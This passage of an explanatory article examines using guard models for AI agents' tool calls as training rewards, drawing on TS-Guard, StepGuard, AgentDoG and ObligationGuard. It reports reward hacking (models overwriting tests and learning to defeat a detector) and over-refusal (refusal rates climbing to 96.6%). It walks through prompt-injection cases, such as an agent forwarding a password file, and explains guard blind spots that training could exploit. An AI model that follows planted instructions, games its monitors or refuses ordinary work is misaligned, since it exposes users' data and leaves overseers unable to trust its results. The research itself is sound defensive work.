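# Using the guard models of deployed AI agents as safety rewards in training

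## What does it mean to reuse an agent's guard model as a training reward?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email client. Developers often run a second model, called a guard model, that reads what the agent is about to do or has done and judges whether it is safe. Guards are meant to stop harmful actions once an agent is in use, but developers can also use their verdicts to score the agent during training. A developer who has built a guard for deployment already has a source of these scores.

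Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. One of the five messages the agent reads is from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward the file `passwords.txt` to an outside address. The agent treats this as part of its job and writes out its next action, a call to `send_email` with the stranger's address as recipient and the password file as attachment. Security researchers call this prompt injection, because someone other than the user has put an instruction into material that the agent reads while working.

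If the agent is already deployed, the guard checks the proposed call against the request for a summary and returns the verdict "unsafe", because nothing in the request justifies the call. The software around the agent then blocks the call. The agent itself has not changed, so it may well write the same call when given a similar inbox, and the guard will have to catch it again.

In training, the agent practises on the same inbox in a simulation. When it forwards a dummy file, the guard processes the record and returns the same verdict as before, but the training system now converts that verdict into a low score. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights to make such attempts less likely. After enough rounds, the agent should read the stranger's message, ignore its instruction and write the summary, whether or not a guard is running.

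### What the guard reads

In every task, the model receives a request, writes a tool call (the name of a tool with its arguments), and receives the result. It uses that result to write the next call, and continues this way until it can give a final reply. The request, calls, results and reply together make up the task's trajectory.

A step-level guard works inside this loop, giving each call a safety label before it runs. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines this label as a function of the proposed call, the history of calls and results, the user's request and, where available, the tool descriptions. In the email case, the guard checks the `send_email` call before the password file leaves the machine.

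A trajectory-level guard reads the record of a whole task. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's paper on a guard of the same name, defines a trajectory as unsafe if at least one of its steps is unsafe. If an agent forwards a password file and then delivers a flawless summary, the trajectory is unsafe, even though the summary alone would not reveal the problem. The trajectory is safe if the agent encounters a stranger's instruction to forward the file and ignores it.

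This wider view is available only at the end of a task, because the laboratory runs its guard once, just before the agent sends its final reply. A long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and checking each one would slow the agent down. The guard's developers concede that a check at this point cannot prevent harm that earlier steps have already done. In the email case, all of the harm is done before the check. However, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a single four-billion-parameter guard that both checks individual calls before execution and audits finished trajectories.

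Step-level guards already run in commercial products. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that evaluates the riskier actions of the company's coding agent before they run, replacing a human who clicks "approve". In one example, similar to the email case, the agent reads a file containing an instruction to post `.env`, which commonly holds keys and passwords, to a web address, and then tries to do so. The classifier does not receive that file because Anthropic withholds tool results from it to keep planted instructions out. It can still block the call because nothing in the user's request requires sending secrets to an outside address. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the check is now standard on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

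### What counts as unsafe, and how often the guard is right

A guard's verdicts are based on a safety specification, which consists of the written rules, categories and labelled examples that define what counts as unsafe. Claude Code's default specification has more than twenty rules for blocking, including rules against sending internal data outside, disabling logs and skipping review on shared code. It also lists places that the user trusts and a few exceptions. Verdicts depend heavily on what the user authorised. If the user had asked the agent to send the password file to a colleague, a very similar `send_email` call might be legitimate. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion.

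Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a guard applies its specification. Recall is the share of unsafe cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, so its recall was 83%. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's own employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. The recall figure is rough because, with only 52 cases, one more miss would lower it by about two percentage points.

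Developers can usually improve one of these numbers by worsening the other. Anthropic's classifier has a fast first stage that, on its own, missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags, which removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. Researchers call it over-defence when a guard flags too many safe actions, and they use the same word when an agent refuses safe tasks.

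### From verdict to changed behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy model, attempts a task. A scoring rule or another model assigns the attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A guard model can provide the reward because this training only requires a way to score attempts, not a written-out right answer.

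Many current methods, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), are group-relative. The policy model attempts the same task several times, often eight or sixteen, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others. It calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

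Suppose the policy model tries the email task eight times and forwards the password file twice. The guard's verdicts give those two attempts a reward of 0 and the other six a reward of 1. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each safe attempt has an advantage of about +0.58 and each unsafe one about −1.73. In the basic form of the method, the advantage applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt, including harmless steps such as opening the inbox. Because all eight attempts open the inbox, the positive and negative effects on that step roughly cancel. The net effect is to make the model less likely to forward the password file, which it did only in the two unsafe attempts.

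If all eight attempts get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the policy model learns nothing from the group. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) addresses this problem in using a guard's verdicts to reward a chat model without tools. Eight responses to each prompt were sampled beforehand, and prompts were dropped if all eight responses were safe or all eight were unsafe.

Their experiment also showed a weakness of using the verdict as the only reward, which is that a model can avoid doing anything unsafe by refusing every request. When the developers rewarded only safe verdicts, the chat model's measured refusal rate with its reasoning mode off rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Trainers therefore combine the guard's verdict with a measure of whether the model did its job.

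### Three uses of one guard

The guard in *AgentDoG 1.5* has three uses, the first of which is filtering training data. The laboratory generated 32,787 pairs of example trajectories for an agent to imitate. The guard then checked whether the supposedly safe trajectory in each pair dealt with the risk, and 28,705 examples passed. Such a filter would keep an example in which the agent ignores the stranger's message and finishes the summary, but remove one labeled "safe" in which the agent attaches the file anyway.

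When used as a reward, the guard judges the policy model's own actions. The laboratory trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 15,222 simulated tasks. The guard's verdict supplied the safety part of the score, and simple rules measured task success. Other training methods keep the verdict separate from the reward and require the policy model to keep unsafe verdicts below a limit. In both cases, the guard acts as a training guard.

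In deployment, the guard model checks the agent at runtime, and an unsafe verdict blocks the action or reply but need not end the task. Mou and colleagues compared aborting the task after a flagged call with returning the guard's reasons to the agent. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, with GPT-4o as the agent and the same guard in both systems. The system that aborted finished 21% of the users' legitimate tasks, while the one that returned the reasons finished 43%. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time in both. Claude Code also returns the denial to the agent and lets it look for a safer route, and it calls in a human after three denials in a row or twenty in total.

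*AgentDoG 1.5* did not, however, apply all three uses to the same agent. It used the filter and the reward to train Qwen3.5-4B, but ran the runtime tests on an agent built on GLM-5.1. The tests therefore measure how the guard performs on an agent that had not gone through the laboratory's training. They do not show how it would perform on one that had learned from its verdicts.

### Training the guard itself

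Many papers on guards also use reinforcement learning, but in most of them the guard is the model being trained. In *RSafe* (2025), for example, the policy model is the guard, and it receives a reward of 1 when its judgment matches the true label and 0 when it does not. Zheng and colleagues give their guard half the reward for the right safety label and the other half for also naming the right type of risk. In the email case, such training would reward the guard for correctly labeling the `send_email` call "unsafe", but it would not train the agent that wrote the call.

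Mou and colleagues train their guard in the same way, and they list as a limitation that the agent and guard learn independently. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes both training a guard and using it as a reward. The laboratory first uses reinforcement learning to improve the guard's diagnoses against known labels, and later uses the guard to reward an agent. Training a guard changes the guard's weights, with rewards that come from human or synthetic labels, whereas using the guard as a reward changes the agent's weights and usually leaves the guard's fixed.

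### What each role demands

A runtime guard judges the actions of an agent whose weights don't change in response to the guard's verdicts, though the agent may try another route after a denial and attackers may rewrite their messages. A developer can therefore measure the guard's recall on a sample of the agent's traffic and expect it to hold as long as the traffic stays similar. Speed also matters a great deal at runtime. The four-billion-parameter version of the AgentDoG guard writes roughly 400 to 500 tokens per verdict at about 0.02 seconds per token, so each verdict takes eight to ten seconds. A user might accept that delay once at the end of a task, but probably not before each of a hundred tool calls.

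A guard used in training shapes the policy it judges, so its errors can have larger effects than they would at runtime. In the earlier example of eight attempts, if one of the two leaks went by a route the guard does not recognise, such as pasting the passwords into a calendar invitation, that attempt would earn a reward of 1 and an advantage of about +0.38. The algorithm would then make it more likely. At runtime, the same miss would let through only one leak. Similarly, a false alarm that blocks a call in Claude Code usually leads to one retry, whereas a policy model that loses reward for a legitimate kind of action may learn to avoid it everywhere.

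Training also gives the policy model many chances to find a gap. In the coding experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a small model made 256 attempts in each of 400 training steps, more than 100,000 in all. The model could cheat by overwriting the tests that graded its code, and a monitor penalised it when it appeared to cheat. The monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it suppressed cheating. The experiments included artificial monitors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time but made random errors, which contain no pattern for a policy model to exploit. These monitors did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

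These monitors looked for cheating in single answers, so the result carries over to guards on tool calls by analogy. The feedback loop is the same, and it can quickly ruin a detector. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), which also used coding tasks, a simple detector based on word frequencies initially had a 96% chance of ranking a random cheating solution as more suspicious than a random honest one. After 240 training steps with the detector as a penalty, that chance fell to 14% on the trained model's own solutions, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A second detector that was not used in that training still flagged 96% of the cheats.

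## What do guard models for tool calls check, and how well do they do it?

An agent trained on a guard's verdicts can only learn about dangers that the guard recognises, so the guard's accuracy matters before anyone uses it as a reward. Three guards from 2026 differ in how much of a task they judge. TS-Guard (Mou and colleagues) judges one tool call at a time, StepGuard (Zheng and colleagues) judges both single calls and finished tasks, and AgentDoG judges only the record of a whole task. All three are small language models, with at most eight billion parameters, that write a short analysis before giving a verdict.

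### Judging a single call

The same tool call can be harmless or harmful depending on what led to it. Mou and colleagues sorted the unsafe calls in agent logs from four existing datasets by cause and by where the danger was. The cause was either a malicious user or an instruction that a third party had planted. The danger was either in the tool itself, if its whole purpose was harmful, or in the arguments the agent gave to an ordinary tool. In the email example, the cause is a planted instruction, and the danger is in the recipient and attachment, since `send_email` is an ordinary tool.

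For each proposed call, TS-Guard produces three outputs in one pass: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and a safety rating of 0 for safe, 0.5 for controversial or 1 for unsafe. For the forwarded password file, the correct outputs are "no", "yes" and 1.

The researchers trained the guard with GRPO on 2,193 calls, each with a label for all three questions. The reward is

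r = 1 − ⅓·(request label wrong) − ⅓·(attack label wrong) − ⅓·(safety label wrong),

where each bracket equals 1 if the guard's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. A guard that rates the `send_email` call as unsafe but overlooks its link to the stranger's message therefore earns ⅔. If the reward covered only the safety rating, the guard would earn full marks for a right verdict with a wrong explanation. The researchers also trained a version with that simpler reward, and it raised more false alarms.

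TS-Guard was tested on TS-Bench, a benchmark of 7,188 labelled calls built by the same team. The calls come from AgentDojo, from AgentHarm (in which users ask agents for help with fraud, cybercrime or harassment) and from Agent Security Bench, which includes tools built for attacks. Three of the ten domains in Agent Security Bench also supplied training data, so that part of the test is closer to what TS-Guard was trained on. If controversial calls count as unsafe, TS-Guard's recall (the share of unsafe calls it flagged) was 94% on Agent Security Bench, 89% on AgentDojo and 97% on AgentHarm.

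The false positive rates, calculated from the published accuracy, recall and class sizes, vary much more. They are about 4% on Agent Security Bench, 7% on AgentDojo and 46% on AgentHarm, where the guard flagged roughly 95 of 206 safe calls. Its accuracy on AgentHarm was still 85% because that part of the test has more than twice as many unsafe calls as safe ones, so a guard that flags nearly everything will score well.

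Guards for chat models did far worse on AgentDojo, where the attacks work through ordinary tools. Qwen3Guard caught 1.7% of the unsafe calls, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 22%. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a guard, caught all the unsafe calls but also flagged 62% of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues attribute this pattern to the planted instruction in the history, which alone sets off many guards. Such a guard would flag the email agent for continuing its summary, even though the agent had ignored the stranger's message.

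TS-Guard's results also depend heavily on how its middle rating, "controversial", is counted. No call in the AgentDojo test has that label, yet the guard gave that rating to about 129 of the 315 unsafe calls it caught. Treating the middle rating as safe instead of unsafe lowers recall from 89% to 53% and reduces false alarms from about 64 to 7. Anyone who reuses the guard as a reward has to decide how to reward a call rated 0.5, and these figures suggest that this choice could matter as much as the choice of guard.

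The guard's explanations also help the agent resist attacks. Attacks using planted instructions from Agent Security Bench succeeded 86.5% of the time against an agent built on Qwen2.5-14B with no guard. The success rate fell to 26% when the agent received only TS-Guard's safety rating after a flagged call, and to 7% when it received the full analysis. A training reward is a single number, so it includes none of this explanation.

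### Separating a dangerous tool from a dangerous use

If most payments in a guard's training data are unsafe and most web searches are safe, the guard may simply learn to flag payments. Zheng and colleagues built a data generator, StepGen, to prevent this. A language model plans a task, including the action at which the agent first goes wrong, and then simulates the task past that action. StepGen then returns to the point just before the unsafe action and writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses the risky step. In the other, it recognises the risk and finishes the user's task another way. StepGen also generates a separate, harmless task that uses the same tools.

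For the email case, the generator would have the agent open the same inbox and see the same five messages in every version. The agent would then forward the password file in one version, decline to in another, and ignore the instruction and write the summary in a third. In the harmless task, the user might actually want to email a file to a colleague. The guard could then no longer infer the answer from the stranger's message or the name `send_email`, so it would have to judge what the agent did.

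Most of the generated material is unusable. In one batch of 5,250 groups, only 1,630 passed both a rule-based check of their structure and a second check by a language model. The researchers trained StepGuard on 7,000 examples, split evenly between safe and unsafe cases and between single calls and whole tasks. The guard first learned to imitate 3,000 model answers. After this stage it was over-defensive, judging 91% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69% of safe ones.

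They then used the other 4,000 examples for reinforcement learning with Balance-GRPO, a version of GRPO that puts more weight on whichever class the guard currently gets wrong more often. Ordinary GRPO gives each answer an advantage A, and Balance-GRPO replaces it with

A′ = c · ω · A.

The factor c corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples in a batch. The factor ω is 1 for the class that is doing better and 1 + λ·gap for the lagging class, where λ is 2. If accuracy on safe cases trails accuracy on unsafe cases by 22 percentage points and the target is an equal score, ω for safe cases is about 1.4. Right and wrong answers about safe actions then change the guard's weights about 40% more than they would without ω.

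Balance-GRPO corrected only part of the over-defence. Ordinary GRPO narrowed the accuracy gap between unsafe and safe cases from 22 points to 13, and Balance-GRPO narrowed it to 8. The Balance-GRPO guard classified 86% of unsafe cases correctly but still flagged 22% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 90.7% of its legitimate tasks with this guard, compared with 85.3% with the ordinary GRPO guard, while the attack success rate was 0.3 points higher.

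Zheng and colleagues report that StepGuard cut the mean attack success rate by 77.3% and reduced utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, by only 2.8 points. The underlying figures support this claim, but they combine two very different results. The researchers tested an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties.

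| | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, StepGuard | Utility, no guard | Utility, StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Mean | 23.15% | 5.25% | 81.5% | 78.7% |

On AgentDojo, the guard stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have succeeded, without reducing utility. On AgentDyn, it stopped 56%, and utility fell by 6.6 points. On AgentHarm, which the average leaves out, the guard lowered the agent's score for carrying out malicious requests from 22.8 to 3.4, but it also lowered the agent's completion of harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%.

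StepGuard's training labels come from language models, so a test against human labels is a useful check. The researchers inspected 100 agent records from an NVIDIA dataset by hand, half of them unsafe. StepGuard missed 6 of the 50 unsafe records and wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 safe ones. TS-Guard and the first version of AgentDoG were right on 56% and 57% of the same records. TS-Guard was built to check single calls, which may explain part of its low score, but the result also shows that a guard's accuracy can drop sharply on unfamiliar data.

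### Diagnosing a whole task

The AgentDoG guard labels trajectories safe or unsafe and also classifies the unsafe ones. The taxonomy in *AgentDoG 1.5* sorts them by risk source (where the danger entered), failure mode (what the agent did wrong) and real-world harm (what damage followed). In the email example, the risk source is an instruction hidden in a message, the failure mode might be acting on a tool's output without checking it, and the harm is a loss of private data. The laboratory's pool of examples covers 15 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 kinds of harm. The laboratory adds categories under these headings for new kinds of agent, such as the destruction of project files for coding agents.

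The laboratory trained the guard on only about 1,000 examples, selected from a larger pool. It calculated how training on each candidate would change the model's weights, and kept the examples whose changes were most closely aligned with the change that would make the model more likely to identify a risk than to overlook it. GPT-5.4 wrote the step-by-step reasoning that the guard learned to imitate.

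The four-billion-parameter version correctly classified 92.2% of the trajectories in R-Judge, an older benchmark of agent records. On ATBench, the laboratory's own benchmark of 1,000 longer trajectories, it correctly classified 72.4%. Its precision and recall imply that it missed about 98 of 497 unsafe trajectories and flagged about 178 of 503 safe ones, a false positive rate of 35%. GPT-5.4 did little better, at 73.7%, so a larger model alone does not fix these errors.

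Small differences between such scores mean little when the scores come from different papers. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on ATBench with their own prompts, it scored 65.9%, almost eight points lower. StepGuard's 71.2% on the same benchmark is therefore not clearly worse than the AgentDoG guard's 72.4%.

The laboratory trained a separate version for the detailed diagnosis. Given an unsafe trajectory, the four-billion-parameter model correctly named the risk source 75.2% of the time, the harm 62.9% of the time, and the failure mode 27.5% of the time. The failure-mode figure is well above chance for about twenty categories, and about twice GPT-5.4's 13.5%. Still, a developer who wanted to penalise some failure modes more than others would be using a label that is wrong nearly three times out of four.

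### Checking only before the reply

The laboratory also used a running agent, OpenClaw with GLM-5.1 as its model, to test the check that runs before the final reply. In the ClawSafety cases, the reply reports that the agent completed a harmful financial action. The AgentHazard cases involve leaks of hidden prompts or other internal instructions, and the CIK-Bench cases involve replies that reveal private content or dangerous text. The table shows how many unsafe replies reached the user.

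| Test | No guard | AgentDoG guard (4B) | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| AgentHazard | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 | 109 of 260 | 109 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench | 33 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 32 of 35 |

These raw counts are safer to use than the percentage differences in *AgentDoG 1.5*, because the two don't always match. For Llama Guard 3 on ClawSafety, the paper lists a fall of 21.25 percentage points, but a fall from 9 to 4 out of 16 is 31.25 points.

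AgentHazard is the only one of the three tests with more than a few dozen cases. On that test, the AgentDoG guard stopped about a third of the leaks and the chat guards stopped none. On CIK-Bench, Llama Guard 3 did slightly better than the AgentDoG guard, perhaps because a guard for chat text can recognise sensitive content in the reply itself. The trial measured unsafe replies and delay, but not how many harmless replies each guard blocked, so a guard that blocked every reply would have had a perfect score.

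The laboratory also limited the trial to cases it considered preventable when the agent replies. It kept only 35 cases from CIK-Bench because many of the original attacks do their damage earlier, through the agent's actions. Even in ClawSafety, withholding a reply that announces a completed transfer would not bring the money back. The laboratory therefore recommends checks on selected tool calls, limits on the agent's permissions and human approval for high-risk actions.

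A late verdict matters much less in training, because mistakes in a simulation do no real harm. A guard whose verdicts come too late at runtime can still score training attempts if those verdicts are accurate enough.

### Actions that the agent should have taken

These guards all look for things the agent did wrong, but an agent can also cause harm by failing to do something. For example, it might be allowed to use a secret key during a task, but then finish without deleting its copy. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a required safety action that the agent has not performed.

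A step-level guard has no obvious way to catch such an omission, because there is no tool call for it to judge. A trajectory-level guard receives the whole record and could detect that the deletion is missing. But the AgentDoG guard checks for an unsafe step, and every step in the key example may be safe. Some training data touch on the problem, such as the 9% of records in StepGen's pool that are categorized as "procedural deviation or inaction", but Feng and colleagues did not test StepGuard.

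In SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether agents write secure code, 57% of GLM-5.3's solutions that worked as intended had omissions (unfulfilled obligations), and 30% involved forbidden actions. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 46% and 34%. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the failures into these groups, and the line between them is not always sharp. For example, one agent added a "remember me" function to a web application without making the server reject expired sessions. This could be either a missing check or insecure code that the agent should not have written.

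To test guards directly, the researchers built ObligationBench from real runs of coding and terminal agents. They collected 5,684 runs, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and label likely cases, and had two experienced software engineers correct the labels. The engineers agreed on the full list of obligations in 82% of cases before discussing their differences. The benchmark has 120 trajectories with 339 unfulfilled obligations in total and 120 with none. Each model has to list what the agent still needed to do.

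Claude Opus 4.8 had the best recall of the 14 existing models, at 49%. No model gave a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the trajectories with obligations. The specialised guards did worse than most general models. Qwen3Guard found 5.6% of the obligations, the AgentDoG guard found 1.8%, and Llama Guard 3 found none.

These numbers somewhat understate the guards' ability to detect obligations, since the guards were not trained to write such lists. A fairer measure is whether a guard reported any obligation at all. The AgentDoG guard reported one for 27% of the trajectories that had an obligation and 17.5% of those that did not, so it barely distinguished the two even by this measure.

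Omissions also seem to become harder for guards to detect as a task goes on. Across five of the stronger models, average recall was 43% when the agent took at most four actions after the earliest obligation arose, and 25% when it took more than sixteen. A longer task also gives the agent more time to forget to delete the copied key.

Training can reduce this blind spot. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 40,000 synthetic trajectories, each generated from a plan that specified which obligations the agent would leave unfulfilled. The resulting guard, ObligationGuard, found 57.5% of the obligations in the benchmark, up from 15.3% before training. It raised a false alarm on 11% of the trajectories without any.

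A coding agent then received ObligationGuard's list when it first tried to finish each task. The share of the 186 SusVibes tasks with a solution that was both working and secure rose from 6.5% (12 tasks) to 15.1% (28 tasks). Simply reminding the agent to recheck its work for safety problems raised the share only to 8.1%. Most tasks still ended without such a solution, largely because the agent could not get the code to work.

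### Which errors would average out in training

The artificial monitors in Wong and colleagues' experiments did well compared with real ones despite their random errors, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a guard has recall r and false positive rate f, and an attempt gets a reward of 1 for a safe verdict and 0 for an unsafe one. Safe attempts then average 1 − f and unsafe attempts average 1 − r, a difference of r − f. As long as this difference is positive and the errors fall equally on all kinds of behaviour, training still favours safe attempts, though it may need more attempts to overcome the noise.

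The table applies this formula to the test results above. The false positive rates for TS-Guard and the AgentDoG guard are calculated from other published figures.

| Guard and test | Recall (r) | False positive rate (f) | r − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard, Agent Security Bench | 94% | 4% | 0.90 |
| TS-Guard, AgentDojo | 89% | 7% | 0.82 |
| TS-Guard, AgentHarm | 97% | 46% | 0.51 |
| StepGuard, human-checked records | 88% | 24% | 0.64 |
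| AgentDoG guard (4B), ATBench | 80% | 35% | 0.45 |

By this measure, even the weakest result gives a usable signal, but the calculation changes if the errors are systematic. Suppose the AgentDoG guard wrongly flags 35% of safe attempts, as it did on ATBench, and never flags one kind of unsafe action. That unsafe action would earn an average reward of 1 and safe behaviour only 0.65, so the false alarms would make the unsafe action more rewarding than behaving safely.

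Many of the errors appear to be systematic. Zheng and colleagues sorted all 575 of StepGuard's errors on their benchmarks by hand. Of the 307 false alarms, 134 were for legitimate uses of sensitive tools, and 79 were for cases in which the agent encountered something suspicious and handled it safely. An agent trained on these verdicts could learn to avoid payment tools, or to abandon a task whenever it finds a planted instruction.

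The 268 misses were more varied. In the largest group, 53 cases, the guard failed to recognise malicious intent. Misunderstood tools, breaches of authorisation or privacy, and risks that built up over several steps accounted for 47 cases each. Errors with varied causes can still be systematic. In one case, StepGuard found no planted instruction, data leak or damage to a system, so it passed an agent that had submitted work under another person's name. It would probably make the same mistake in similar cases.

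One of these weaknesses comes from the training data. When the researchers added 1,000 examples of openly harmful requests to it, StepGuard's accuracy on the AgentHarm part of TS-Bench rose by 8.3 points. Adding examples of one kind would not have helped this much if the errors had been random.

Guards' verdicts also vary somewhat at random. Zheng and colleagues found that each guard's verdicts flipped more often on the class, safe or unsafe, that it judged less accurately. TS-Guard's flip rate was 8.6% on unsafe cases and 0.7% on safe ones. But it missed 25% of the unsafe cases in that comparison, so unstable verdicts probably explain only some of its misses. When the researchers ran StepGuard three times with settings that always choose the most likely next word, its accuracy on TS-Bench varied by less than half a point. With such settings, rerunning the guard will rarely correct an error.

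Omissions could be the hardest errors to remove, because a guard can both miss them and raise false alarms about the actions that would correct them. If an agent leaves a copy of a secret key behind, a guard that checks only for forbidden actions would usually give a safe verdict. Deleting the copy requires another call to a sensitive tool, and many of StepGuard's false alarms involve calls of this kind. If the guard flagged even a few of those deletions, training would teach the agent to leave the copy behind.

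## How is a guard's verdict turned into a reward or a cost?

A guard model outputs a label and often an explanation, but a learning algorithm needs a number. Developers can convert this output into a number in several ways, and their choice affects how much harm the guard's errors do in training.

### A yes-or-no verdict or a probability

The simplest conversion is the 1-or-0 reward used in the earlier examples. If the guard is a language model, it also assigns a probability, p, to the word "unsafe", and a developer can use 1 − p as the reward. An attempt for which the guard gives "unsafe" a 30% probability then gets a reward of 0.7 instead of 1.

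Suppose an agent attempts the email task four times. In the first attempt, it ignores the stranger's message and writes the summary. In the second, it forwards the password file. In the third, it pastes the passwords into a calendar invitation, and the guard misses the leak. In the fourth, it ignores the stranger and emails the summary to the user, but the guard wrongly flags the call. The table shows each attempt's reward and its advantage within the group.

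| Attempt | Probability of "unsafe" | Yes-or-no reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe summary | 0.05 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.95 | +1.26 |
| Forwarded file | 0.95 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.05 | −1.41 |
| Leak by calendar (missed) | 0.30 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.70 | +0.52 |
| Summary sent to the user (wrongly flagged) | 0.60 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −0.37 |

With yes-or-no rewards, the calendar leak that the guard missed has the same advantage as the safe summary, so training reinforces both equally. The harmless email that the guard wrongly flagged is penalized as heavily as the forwarded file. Graded rewards make both errors smaller, but the leak's advantage is still positive and the harmless email's is still negative. The improvement also depends on the guard giving intermediate probabilities when it is wrong. If it gave the leak a 0.05 probability of being unsafe, the leak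 would again get the same reward as the safe summary.

Because identical rewards produce no advantages, four flagged leaks teach the agent as little as four safe summaries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe attempts as

1 − sᴳ − (1 − s)ᴳ,

where s is the chance that one attempt is safe and G is the size of the group. If 95% of attempts are safe, only 19% of groups of four are mixed, and 34% of groups of eight. The formula is symmetrical, so an agent that leaks in 95% of its attempts is equally unlikely to produce a group that teaches it to stop.

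Chen and colleagues trained models that reason before answering a single prompt and do not use tools. In half of the groups of eight responses to harmful prompts, every response was unsafe. On difficult prompts, the unsafe responses also became more varied during training. The researchers attribute this to a common extra term in the training objective that rewards variety, which does not steer the model toward safe responses when every response is unsafe. As part of their remedy, they also train the model to imitate a written safe answer to each harmful prompt. Their full method cut one model's average error, which combines harmful answers and needless refusals, from 22.6% to 1.7%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 24.9%.

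Graded rewards break many of these ties, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. Four safe attempts with rewards of 0.97, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98 have advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1. These are as large as the advantages for a leak and a safe summary in the table. Some versions of GRPO omit this division.

### A probability reward tested on chat models

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of reward using the same judge, Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a statement about a response is true. The researchers used Jev to train two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on single prompts and responses. They did not test agents or tool calls.

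For harmful prompts, the reward was either 1 minus the probability that the response was harmful, or 1 if that probability was below one half and 0 otherwise. For other prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability that the model had refused. The researchers trained each version twice with different random seeds, and the table gives both results for Llama. Attack success is the share of 300 harmful HarmBench requests that the model fulfilled, and the win rate compares how the trained and original models answered general instructions.

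| Reward | Attack success | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 50% |
| Yes-or-no | 16.3% and 16.7% | 27.5% and 33.9% |
| Probability | 4.0% and 15.3% | 22.7% and 34.1% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 1.7% and 3.3% | 59.4% and 53.2% |

The probability reward did much better than the yes-or-no reward in one run and about the same in the other, so the attack results alone are weak evidence for it. The two rewards differed more clearly in the harm that Jev missed. Using Qwen3Guard as a separate check, the researchers counted responses to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe but Jev confidently passed. These rose from 2.4% to 3.9% of responses in one run with yes-or-no rewards and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other, but fell in all eleven runs with probability rewards across the two chat models.

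Ties may explain part of this difference. In Llama's training on harmful prompts, all eight rewards were identical in 92% of groups with the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70–75% with the probability reward.

The probability reward did not remove Jev's blind spot, though. Total harm fell faster than the harm that Jev confidently passed, so in most runs the missed cases made up a growing share of the remaining harm. In one Llama run, that share rose from 12.5% to 32%. These figures probably overstate the problem, because when people reviewed a sample of responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, they judged only 13% harmful. But some of the errors are real. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and a probability reward gives such responses close to the maximum reward.

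The loss of helpfulness has a simpler cause, which is that the original reward only discouraged refusals on harmless prompts, so a poor answer could earn as much as a good one. Lee and colleagues had Jev rate these answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and added a quarter of the rating to the reward. Llama then beat its original version on general instructions. Qwen's win rate also rose, from 17% and 20% to 44% and 47%, but stayed below that of the original. The added term did not reliably prevent over-refusal either. On a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Qwen refused 70% in one run and 27% in the other, up from 18% before training.

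It is uncertain whether these results apply to guards for tool calls. Many of these guards write an analysis before their verdict, which may push the probability of the final word so close to 0 or 1 that it adds little to the verdict itself. TS-Guard also has a middle rating of 0.5, and Lee and colleagues did not test rewards with three levels.

### Which actions get the credit

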